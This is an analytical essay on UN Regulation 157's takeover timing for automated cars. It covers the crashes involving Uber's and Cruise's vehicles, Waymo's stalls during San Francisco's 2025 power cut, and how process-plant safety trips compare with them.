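The regulation came into force on January 22, 2021, for passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. A June 2022 supplement extended it to goods vehicles, according to *UN R157* in GlobalAutoRegs' online database of vehicle rules. The January 2023 amendments raised the top speed to 130 km/h but required any system that goes faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during the minimal-risk maneuver.

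| | 2021 text | 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h, or 60 km/h if the car cannot change lanes during the maneuver |
| Stopping place | In its own lane | The place with the least achievable risk, with a lane change if the system is capable of it |
| Latest escalation | 4 s | 4 s |
| Earliest start of the maneuver | 10 s | 10 s |
| Braking during the maneuver | 4 m/s² or less, as an aim | 4 m/s² or less, as an aim |
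| Availability check | Two signs in 30 s, then a warning of 15 s at most | The same |

A car that can only stop in its own lane is limited to 60 km/h, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is more dangerous when the cars behind it are travelling at 130 km/h than when they are moving slowly.

The waiting times did not change. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, reproduces the original text, which already included the availability check and the four-second escalation. Keeping the same ten seconds at twice the speed is defensible if drivers need that time only to put down what they are doing, because that does not take longer in a faster car. It is harder to defend if they also need time to read the traffic, since an error in the first seconds of manual driving has worse consequences at higher speeds.

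The 2023 text also made operating the direction indicator a trigger for a takeover request. The 2021 text only required the car to stop after a collision, but under the 2023 text it must respond as national traffic law demands and issue a takeover request.

### Why ten seconds

Neither the regulation's introduction nor paragraph 5.4.4.1 gives a reason for the number. We can still work out its effect from the text and compare that with the evidence on drivers.

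The ten seconds are a legal minimum. The maneuver starts "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand", so a manufacturer may wait longer, and the paragraph sets no maximum. Other provisions limit the wait indirectly. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. Every request must also leave enough time for a safe transition to manual driving. A manufacturer who knew that its drivers needed 14 seconds could not meet this requirement merely by citing the ten-second minimum.

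The floor lets the driver count on the car to keep driving for ten seconds while they put the tablet away, unless there is a severe failure. It does not guarantee that an unforeseen event will be at least ten seconds away, because the car issues a request for such an event only on detecting it. If the event is closer than that, the automation has to deal with the obstacle itself.

Ten seconds only roughly matches the evidence on how long people need to take over. It is far above the average takeover time, but some of the distracted drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' simulator took longer than that, and people woken from sleep can need much longer. Ten seconds is thus a plausible allowance for most drivers who are awake but distracted. The regulation does not rely on everyone taking over by then, because it requires an automatic stop for those who haven't.

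### Later supplements

Since 2023 the UN has made smaller amendments to the regulation. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Supplement 4 in June 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it restricts ordinary lane changes to suitable roads. It also revises the terms for the system's status after an engine start, the event that ends the lock in paragraph 5.5.5.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) mentions no change to the four-second escalation, the ten-second wait or the availability check in its descriptions of the 2026 proposals. Supplement 5, which went to a vote in June, would exclude lane-keeping systems already approved under the new UN regulation for automated driving systems. In May the United Kingdom proposed changes to the general safety clause and to the reporting of critical incidents. In September the responsible working party approved further drafts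 on safety management and on consultation between national authorities, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for a vote in March 2027.

### Regulation 185

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum adopted UN Regulation 185, the new regulation for automated driving systems, together with a parallel global technical regulation. Both cover more than lane keeping. They distinguish features that need a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over on request, from features that don't. This distinction is close to the one between Level 3 and Level 4. Only features with a fallback user need a takeover time budget, because the others don't rely on a person to take over.

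The 2026 rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the stopped state at the end of a fallback, replacing the older "minimal risk condition". The new term implies only that the risk has been reduced. Stopping in a live traffic lane is less dangerous than driving on without a capable driver, but few people would say it carries the least possible risk.

If Supplement 5 takes effect, Regulation 157 and its ten-second minimum wait will not apply to a lane-keeping system approved under Regulation 185. Any minimum wait for a car with such a system would have to come from Regulation 185 or from the manufacturer's own evidence about its drivers.

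UN vehicle regulations usually come into force some months after adoption. According to the United Nations treaty record, Regulation 157 is dated June 24, 2020, and entered into force on January 22, 2021. The amendments that raised the speed limit took about as long, from June 2022 to January 2023. The same interval would bring Regulation 185 into force in January 2027. The global technical regulation has no comparable date for drivers, because each country must first put it into national law.

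### Level 3 cars in late 2026

The new rules come as the best-known Level 3 systems are disappearing from new cars. BMW is discontinuing its system, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot. For these two makers, the ten-second wait now matters mainly in cars already sold, some of which will be on the road for another decade or more.

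## How far ahead the system must see trouble coming

A ten-second wait helps only if the car recognizes the difficulty early enough to fit the wait in. Regulation 157 sorts difficulties by how much warning the car has and attaches a different duty to each kind. In the United Nations text of 2023, the three kinds are:

| Kind of event | Definition | What the car must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned event | A situation known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the route (2.4) | Ask early enough to be at a standstill before the event if nobody answers (5.4.2.1) |
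| Unplanned event | Unknown in advance but very likely to happen, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck (2.5) | Ask on detecting it (5.4.2.2) |
| Imminent collision risk | A collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent (2.6) | Brake hard or swerve at once, without asking (5.3) |

The regulation requires the lead time to cover both the wait and the stop (L ≥ B + F) only for planned events. For an unplanned event, the lead time depends on how early the sensors detect it. The system keeps driving after an emergency maneuver, so someone watching a film may learn of the hazard only from the braking and a light on the display.

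The same obstacle can fall into any of these categories, depending on when the car gets information about it. The regulation gives roadworks as an example of an unplanned event, but if they are already on the car's map when the driver switches the system on, they meet the definition of a planned event because they are known in advance. Without that data, a camera might detect the barrier at 400 m, and the car would then have to request a takeover immediately. If a truck hides the barrier until the car is 100 m away and travelling at 130 km/h, a collision is imminent, because braking from that speed at 5 m/s² takes 130 m.

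### The distances

A car that waits for B seconds at speed v and then brakes at a constant rate a needs this much road:

distance = v × B + v² / (2a)

A car at 130 km/h travels 361 m if it waits ten seconds before braking, then another 163 m as it stops at the regulation's limit of 4 m/s², for a total of 524 m. The table also covers a car that slows down while it waits.

| Speed at the request | Slowing during the wait | Distance to standstill | Time to standstill |
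| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | None | 201 m | 14 s |
| 60 km/h | 1 m/s² | 122 m | 12 s |
| 130 km/h | None | 524 m | 19 s |
| 130 km/h | 1 m/s² | 396 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 2 m/s² | 294 m | 14 s |

The regulation requires a much shorter forward detection range: at least 46 m for a system that drives at up to 60 km/h, and 150 m for one that drives at up to 130 km/h. For comparison, a test vehicle that Uber operated in 2018 had lidar (a laser scanner) with a range of over 100 m and radar with a range of up to 180 m, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A car with a detection range of 180 m could hold its speed for ten seconds and still stop in time only if it was travelling at about 54 km/h or less.

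The required ranges make more sense as distances for stopping without help. The regulation derives them from braking at 5 m/s², which takes 130 of the 150 m at top speed. The car covers the other 20 m in about half a second. If spray or wear shortens the detection range, the system must lower its maximum speed to match. Under the regulation, a range of 90 m is enough for 100 km/h. A car that meets the minimum can therefore avoid a stationary obstacle by itself, but if it kept going at 130 km/h while waiting for its driver, it would reach the obstacle in about four seconds.

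Slowing down during the wait helps a lot, but not enough to close the gap. To stop within about 180 m from 130 km/h, the car would have to brake at 3.6 m/s² throughout the ten-second wait. That is nearly as hard as the braking in the minimal-risk maneuver, and the regulation normally forbids stopping during the wait.

Gentle early braking also prevents some emergencies. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a paper in the repository of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared models for deciding which motorway collisions an automated car should be able to prevent. The two models then in Regulation 157 assumed a driver who either does nothing or brakes fully. Substantially fewer situations were unpreventable under a model of a defensive driver, who slows comfortably when a risk begins to appear.

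These calculations are most demanding for a solid obstacle in the car's lane. A car usually doesn't have to stop before it reaches rain, and one that has lost the lane markings may be able to follow the traffic slowly for ten seconds. At motorway speed, though, the automation must either handle an obstacle without the driver or be warned of it by a source other than its own sensors.

### How often the system is surprised

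If a system foresees its limits well, most of the events it faces will be planned, and few will be imminent when it detects them. The proportions of planned, unplanned and imminent events therefore measure foresight. Cars approved under Regulation 157 already collect this data, because each must carry a recorder that logs the start of every emergency maneuver and every takeover request with its cause, including whether the event was planned or unplanned.

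There seem to be no published totals from these recorders. Once a recorder's memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. According to a footnote in the regulation, the responsible working party was considering a capacity of 2,500 entries, which it equated with six months of use.

Short motorway trips can inflate the proportion of takeover requests that are planned. Someone who drives two junctions along a motorway every day gets a planned request on each trip, even though the system hasn't had to detect anything difficult in advance. Unplanned requests and emergency maneuvers per 1,000 km would be a better way to compare systems, provided that they drove on similar roads.

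The nearest public evidence comes from Level 2 cars, whose drivers mostly take over without a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They removed unclear cases and those in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. The remaining 6,206 takeovers (38%) happened while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic.

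Many of the other 62% accompanied maneuvers that could have been predicted from a route or a map, such as turns. But drivers also change lanes on impulse, and the 62% includes the unclear cases. So the split gives only a rough idea of how many difficulties are foreseeable, and is weak evidence of how many a Level 3 system would detect in advance.

In takeovers that involved braking or steering, 65.6% of drivers had begun to act before the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement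 on average. A lead time that ends when the driver first touches the controls is therefore too short, because the situation often gets worse before braking takes effect.

### Warnings from outside the car

Map data, roadworks notices and radio messages from the roadside can reach a car long before an obstacle comes into view. With enough notice, the 524 m needed at 130 km/h is no longer a problem, and the car can ask for help at whatever distance suits the driver.

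An experiment in the European project L3Pilot tested a warning that on-board sensors would struggle to give. The lead vehicle moved aside on a test track to reveal a stationary object, and the researchers compared takeover requests issued 9 and 18 seconds before a collision (described in Pipkorn, 2021). The researchers knew where the object was, but on an ordinary road a vehicle ahead may hide one until the last few seconds, so an 18-second warning would normally have to come from outside the car.

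According to *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Increased Predictability*, the HADRIAN project used road infrastructure in a field demonstration on European roads to extend how far ahead automated vehicles could predict conditions. The paper leaves the performance results to other publications.

A larger project, Hi-Drive, aimed to reduce the number of takeover requests by filling gaps in the conditions under which automation can operate. L3Pilot's prototypes had met many such gaps during a journey, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Hi-Drive put its technologies into 37 prototype vehicles, and RWTH Aachen reports that they made the stretches where automation could operate significantly less fragmented. This should reduce the number of requests but won't necessarily make them earlier, because the car can still reach a remaining gap without having detected it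 in advance.

Outside information also goes out of date. If a road crew moves its barriers overnight and nobody updates the map, the car must rely on its sensors again.

### Predicting a disengagement

To anticipate trouble that no map shows, researchers have trained models to predict disengagements, whether the system or a human causes them. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) trained a network to estimate whether the driving software's choice of speed or steering angle would fail at any point in the next two seconds, so that the car could alert the driver.

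Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) aimed for a longer warning in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. They treated the car as a black box and trained a model on sensor data from up to ten seconds before earlier disengagements. A later version, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, averages the probabilities from two models. One recognizes difficult scenes, such as crowded intersections, in camera images, and the other detects sudden braking or swerving in the car's motion data. On 14 hours of automated driving recorded by BMW, the combined system predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false positive rate of 20%.

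Because disengagements are rare, that false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose the car makes a prediction every ten seconds and disengages once an hour. Of the roughly 360 predictions each hour, about 72 would be false alarms. Some would merge into a single warning, but a driver who got a takeover request each time would soon switch the system off. A prediction this uncertain is better suited to actions that cause little disruption when it is wrong, such as leaving a longer gap to the car in front.

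Seven seconds is also short. If the trouble is at a fixed place ahead, a car at 130 km/h has 253 m left and needs 163 m to stop at 4 m/s². It can wait 2.5 seconds for its driver before it must brake, slightly less than the average takeover time in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* acknowledges that the model can predict only the kinds of situation it has seen before. Kuhn responds that each critical moment on a test drive supplies a new training example that every car in the fleet can use.

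The results of a more recent benchmark are less encouraging. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,793 takeovers from everyday driving with Level 2 systems. In one version of the task, the models could see the driver's use of the brake, accelerator and steering. Another version withheld those signals and ended every recording at least one second before the driver intervened, so the models had to anticipate the takeover from the road, the driver's behavior and the car's motion.

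With a limit of one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers when given the driver's inputs. Without those inputs, no model caught more than 2%, so most of the apparent skill had come from detecting takeovers already under way. Giving the models 30 to 60 seconds of earlier data instead of 5 made little difference.

BATON does not refute the results from the BMW data, partly because the researchers counted false alarms differently in the two studies. Drivers also initiated 92.5% of the takeovers in BATON, so the models had to predict when a person would decide to intervene, which may be harder than recognizing that the automation is close to its limits. Wang and colleagues think that better measurements of the driver, such as gaze or physiological signals, are the most promising way forward. Those measurements might help predict what drivers do, but they would not help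 a car detect a barrier around a bend.

Wang and Zhou found one warning sign in the traffic. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then applied it to the assisted driving beforehand. A disengagement was more likely to follow when the system closed on the car ahead more aggressively than the model predicted. The comparison extended only one second ahead, so it might help a car brake earlier but would leave no time to wait for human help.

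### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data:

| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
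| 5.6 s | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification alternated between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle, outside the SUV's path |
| 1.5 s | It classified her as "other", partly in the path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It classified her as a bicycle, fully in the path, when steering around her was no longer possible |
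| 0.2 s | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. The SUV was roughly 108 m away at 71 km/h, and braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in about 49 m, leaving room for a short wait before braking. But the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it disregarded an object's previous movements whenever it reclassified the object. It kept treating her as either stationary or traveling along the next lane. The lead time was therefore 1.2 seconds, counted from when the system recognized the problem.

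By then the SUV had about 22 m left, and stopping at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 m. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary maneuvers, so it had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency. During that second, the system would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take control. The system gave no alert when the second began. When the second ended, the software still did not brake hard, because it was not designed to use maximum braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

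Uber relied on the operator to notice the hazard and intervene. She looked down toward her phone 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control 3 seconds after the system alerted her to an ordinary disengagement, but this time the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That is a fair judgment of a supervisor, whose job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. But it does not justify the one-second pause, which could help only if the operator was already reacting to the pedestrian. The NTSB also found that the restriction on emergency braking had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

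Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death without the operator's help. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. In 17 variations the SUV missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

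After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep its record of an object's movements when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while the experimental system is driving.

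## Where to stop, and the harm a stop can do

Even when a car has enough warning to stop, its software still has to choose where. Regulation 157 calls the candidates "target stop areas" and gives as examples an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. The best place depends partly on what has failed, because the options need different amounts of working equipment:

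| Where the car stops | What must still work | Danger that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight ahead | Brakes | The car leaves its lane on a bend, and traffic behind may hit it |
| Within its lane | Brakes, steering and a way to follow the lane | Traffic behind may hit it |
| On the shoulder | The same, plus sensing to the front, side and rear | A collision during the lane change, or with a vehicle using the shoulder |
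| At a safer place farther on | Nearly all of the automation, for longer | The fault gets worse on the way |

The international standard ISO 23793-1 treats the straight stop and the in-lane stop as separate types of minimal-risk maneuver. The difference matters on bends. If a car braking from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² goes straight on a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, it stops about 0.6 m to one side of its proper path, so it probably stays in its lane. From 130 km/h it stops 13 m to one side, which puts it off the road or across several lanes. A straight stop at motorway speed therefore makes sense only when the car can no longer steer. If the car can steer but can't detect the lane markings, paragraph 5.5.1 of the regulation requires it to follow a suitable path based on the traffic and the road layout.

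The minimal-risk maneuver must end in a standstill, but a car that brakes gently can cover some distance first to reach a safer place. How far it should drive depends on what has failed. If an emergency bay is 600 m ahead, which takes 27 seconds at 80 km/h, driving on to it is reasonable with one blocked camera but reckless with failing brakes.

### Reaching the shoulder

Under paragraph 5.2.6.5, a car may change lanes only if it can sense far enough to the front, side and rear, no failure prevents a safe lane change, and the target lane has enough space or soon will. Under paragraph 5.2.6.5.2, a lane change during a minimal-risk maneuver must also reduce the risk to the occupants and other road users. Where appropriate, the car must first slow down, for example to match the traffic in the lane it is entering.

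The United Nations regulation allows somewhat riskier lane changes during a minimal-risk maneuver than in ordinary driving, to get the car out of traffic. In an ordinary lane change, the car may not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap between them must never shrink below the distance the car travels in one second. During the maneuver, the car should aim to keep the other vehicle's braking to 3.7 m/s² or less. The minimum gap halves if the car is moving toward the shoulder or a slower lane, so at 100 km/h it falls from 28 m to 14 m.

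A shoulder may have traffic on it too. When the sensors detect nobody approaching on it, the car must still assume that a vehicle is coming just beyond their range, either at 80 km/h or at 40 km/h above the car's own speed, whichever is lower. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the regulation lets it stop on the lane marking, partly in the way of passing traffic.

### A stationary car on a fast road

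The danger from behind when a vehicle stops in its lane grows quickly with speed, although paragraph 5.5.1 gives no figures for the risk of such a stop. For example, a following driver who takes 2 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 61 m to stop from 60 km/h and 203 m from 130 km/h.

If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 m away, a driver at 60 km/h stops well short of it, while a driver at 130 km/h hits it at about 115 km/h. Swerving might avoid the crash if the next lane is free. This supports the 60 km/h limit for systems that can only stop in their own lane.

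The calculation covers one approaching driver. On a busy road, many drivers approach a stationary car before somebody moves it, and each has to notice it in time, so the risk of an in-lane stop depends on how long the car stays there as well as where it stops. A queue eventually forms and protects the car, but the danger then moves to the back of the queue.

### The Cruise crash

It would be easy to conclude that a car should always get out of the lane if it can. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, tried to do this in San Francisco and dragged a woman along the road. Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

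| Time from impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 s | A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.8 s | She entered the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h, and its software registered a side impact |
| 0.2 s | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stopped |
| 1.83 s | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
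| Within 5 s | Remote staff connected to its video and sound |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, triggered a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | The car came to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

The woman survived with severe injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the engineering consultancy Exponent identified. The software did not detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about the car's position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

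This was partly because the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar just before the impact. The software had also lost track of her. It braked for an object in the road ahead that it treated as a possible vulnerable road user, without connecting it to the person it had detected 3 seconds earlier. A side camera captured her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

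A pull-over suits a minor side impact because it gets a damaged car out of the way and nobody is likely to be underneath. It was wrong here because it depended on a diagnosis the software had made in an instant from poor data. The car had already stopped on a street with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h), and staying there would have had little downside, but it waited about a twentieth of a second before starting the maneuver.

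Remote staff later said they had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps. They connected while the car was already pulling over, so even a short wait might have let them stop it, though they would have needed a few more seconds to understand the video. Koopman recommends such a wait after any detected collision, and argues that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous. Cruise had faced intense criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, and he suggests that this motivated the design.

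The slip detection limited the harm, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In a description quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the company acknowledged that the collision detection could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still.

### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, cars from another company, Waymo, caused trouble in the same city by staying where they were. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could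 handle them.

In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that after a car asks for confirmation, it waits until somebody answers. In timeout-default terms, the cars were holding, and the design relied on a prompt reply. Requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that operated in the affected area recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, a category the commission intends for cars that cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but at least 63 ended only when somebody retrieved the car manually. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for congestion and other ordinary reasons, so it is an upper limit on the number of long waits at dark lights. The total counts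 stops, not cars, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

City agencies supplied the other half of the account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They identified 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In three cases, Waymo cars interfered with the fire department's work:

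- A car blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it before other units could get in.
- A car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- A car blocked a unit heading to another fire. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. Seven of the 42 reports involved blocked public transport, including one vehicle that waited 41 minutes. The agencies warn that their staff were too busy to record everything, and that they cannot always separate the cars' effects from the outage's. The ambulance delay is still a clear case of harm from a stop, since the agencies recorded its cause and duration.

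Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Ending new trips did not clear the cars already stopped in the street. The staff shortage affected remote assistance and the hotline at the same time. At a hearing in March, Waymo attributed the delays in both to the same surge in requests.

Since the outage, Waymo has gained the ability to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and has added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. SFCTA reports that the company also gave its hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems. Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars each remote operator serves.

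These changes should help in the next power cut, but none that Waymo described to the commission limits how long a car waits for an answer. An earthquake or other unexpected event could cause another surge of requests that the regional marking does not prevent.

### When a stop counts as success

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith again called for a minimum standard in J3016's definition of "minimal risk condition". He argues that if a car waits for help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not, its system is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

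The same question arose at the United Nations in 2026, during the drafting of Regulation 185. Annex 3 lists occurrences that manufacturers are expected to report, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. In *ADS* (2026), a proposal submitted in April, SAE interprets the regulation as not requiring a report if the car reaches the condition in an unsafe stopping place, or if it gets into conflicts with other road users on the way there. SAE also notes that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place.

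A second proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), is stricter about design goals. It would clarify that systems with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules when they leave the conditions they are designed for. Together, the two positions have the odd result that a car that stops on a railway crossing has missed its design goal, but its manufacturer does not have to report a failure.

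Smith's minimum standard would remove this oddity, because such a stop would not count. But a strict standard would also record a failure for the car with the broken driveshaft. Reporting the place and duration of every stop would not require settling the definition first. The San Francisco agencies want this information for their emergency planning, but Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its regular reports on stoppages.

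SAE was commenting on a draft, and its criticism may not fit the adopted text exactly, because UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes to the fallback requirements among the amendments made before the June vote. Guidance on interpreting the regulation was still in preparation, with a refined version expected for a working-party session in mid-September (UNECE, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

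### Comparing expected harm

Designers can compare stopping options by their expected harm. For each option, they multiply the chance of each bad outcome by its severity and add up the results.

After a collision like the one in San Francisco, a car can stay put and risk a crash from behind, or pull over and risk dragging somebody. If the two outcomes are about equally severe, pulling over is better only when the chance that somebody is underneath is smaller than the chance that another vehicle hits the stationary car.

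How confident the software must be before moving the car depends on where the car has stopped, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that on a slow city street, one stationary car in 10,000 gets hit during a 30-second wait for remote staff. The car should then move only if its software estimates a probability above 99.99% that nobody is underneath. On an unlit motorway, the risk might be one in 100, and 99% would be enough. The Cruise software had just braked for an object it treated as a possible person, so it had no basis for either level of confidence.

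Adding up the harm car by car works only if the cars stop independently. When many stop for the same reason, each one also lengthens the wait for the others. Suppose there are ten remote assistants who each need one minute per request. If ten cars ask at once, they all get an answer after one minute and block the road for a total of 10 car-minutes. If 100 cars ask at once, the last ten wait ten minutes, and the total rises 55-fold to 550 car-minutes.

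The real figure could be worse, because these numbers hold only if a car can leave as soon as it gets its answer. Smith points out that some of the Waymo cars were blocking each other, so staff may have to free particular cars first. If they answered requests in the order they arrived, they would spend time on cars that still could not move.

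## Automatic trips in process plants

When the level in a fuel tank or the pressure in a chemical reactor passes a set limit, the protection equipment usually acts without waiting for an operator. It trips the plant, closing a valve or opening a circuit breaker to cut off whatever is feeding the hazard. Operators can intervene earlier, when an alarm sounds at a lower limit, and they find the fault and restart the plant afterward. A trip does not depend on how busy the control room is, unlike the Waymo cars in San Francisco, which waited for remote staff who were too busy to answer.

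Engineers call this equipment a safety instrumented system. It consists of a sensor, a logic solver that compares the sensor's reading with the limit, and a "final element" such as a valve or breaker. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of the standard IEC 61511, covers such systems from specification to maintenance, so that a plant can rely on them to reach or keep a safe state.

### How long the plant has

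Process safety time is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. This definition comes from the standard IEC 61508-2 and appears in *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users.

The trip system can't use all of that time. A tank gauge might stick two hours before the tank overflows, but the trip acts only when the level reaches the trip point, perhaps ten minutes before the overflow. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade journal, distinguishes the two intervals and calls the shorter one the available response time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for a British professional body, uses "process safety time" for the shorter interval, because the time of the original failure may be unknown. A figure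 for process safety time is therefore hard to interpret unless its starting point is given.

### Adding up the response

A common rule of thumb requires the whole response to take less than half the process safety time, counted from the trip point. Suppose a petrol tank has a surface area of 500 m² and a trip switch 30 cm below the overflow. That leaves room for 150 m³. A pipeline delivering 900 m³ an hour, or 15 m³ a minute, fills it in 10 minutes, so the process safety time is 600 seconds. The response has four steps (with invented times):

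| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| The switch responds to the rising level | 10 s |
| The logic solver sends its command | 1 s |
| The valve closes | 240 s |
| Petrol already past the valve runs into the tank | 20 s |
| Total | 271 s |

This passes because 271 seconds is less than half of 600. Even if petrol keeps arriving at the full rate for that whole time, the level rises by 14 cm and stops 16 cm below the overflow. The valve causes almost all of the delay, but a faster one isn't always an option because abruptly stopping a long column of liquid can damage the pipeline.

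An alarm 50 cm below the trip switch would give an operator a time budget of 16 minutes and 40 seconds to stop the delivery before the trip acts. If that budget runs out, the trip still has its full 600 seconds.

Dearden considers the half rule somewhat arbitrary. He says the margin is meant to allow for equipment that slows with age as deposits build up and seals wear. Requiring a factor of two amounts to assuming that the response slows by 7% a year, compounded, over ten years between overhauls. That is far too pessimistic for an electrical switch and could be too optimistic for a valve in a dirty liquid.

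He would estimate how much each component slows down over its service life, then add up the response times at the end of that life. The total must be less than the process safety time minus an allowance for a switch that trips late. If the switch in the example trips 2 cm too high, the tank takes in another 10 m³, which takes 40 seconds and leaves 560 seconds for the response.

If the valve takes 300 seconds to close when new, the total is 331 seconds. On clean petrol, Dearden suggests assuming that the response times of valves and sensors increase by 2% a year, which brings the total to about 400 seconds after ten years, well below 560. In a liquid that leaves deposits, he would start from 7%, and the valve alone would then take 604 seconds. The valve fails the half rule in both cases, though it is adequate on clean petrol. Dearden offers his percentages "for want of anything better" and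 wants plants to replace them with their own measurements, such as from tests after 3, 6 and 12 months.

### Counting on an operator

To "credit" an operator's action in a safety analysis is to assume that the operator will carry it out in time. Specialists disagree about whether such actions belong under IEC 61511. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, describes a long-running committee dispute about whether an alarm that prompts somebody to push a button counts as a safety instrumented function. Kenexis president Ed Marszal says it does not, because there is no automatic loop.

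The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared the failure rates of automatic controls and human operators when it considered automating more of what reactor operators do. NRC's *Item B-17* assumes that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 during the stressful period just after a fault and once in 1,000 later on. Under these assumptions, relying on a person in the first few minutes leads to a hundred times as many failures. The NRC assumed these rates in 1982 to rank the issue against others, and it called the uncertainties very large. It closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, reasoning that operators by then had better training and emergency procedures.

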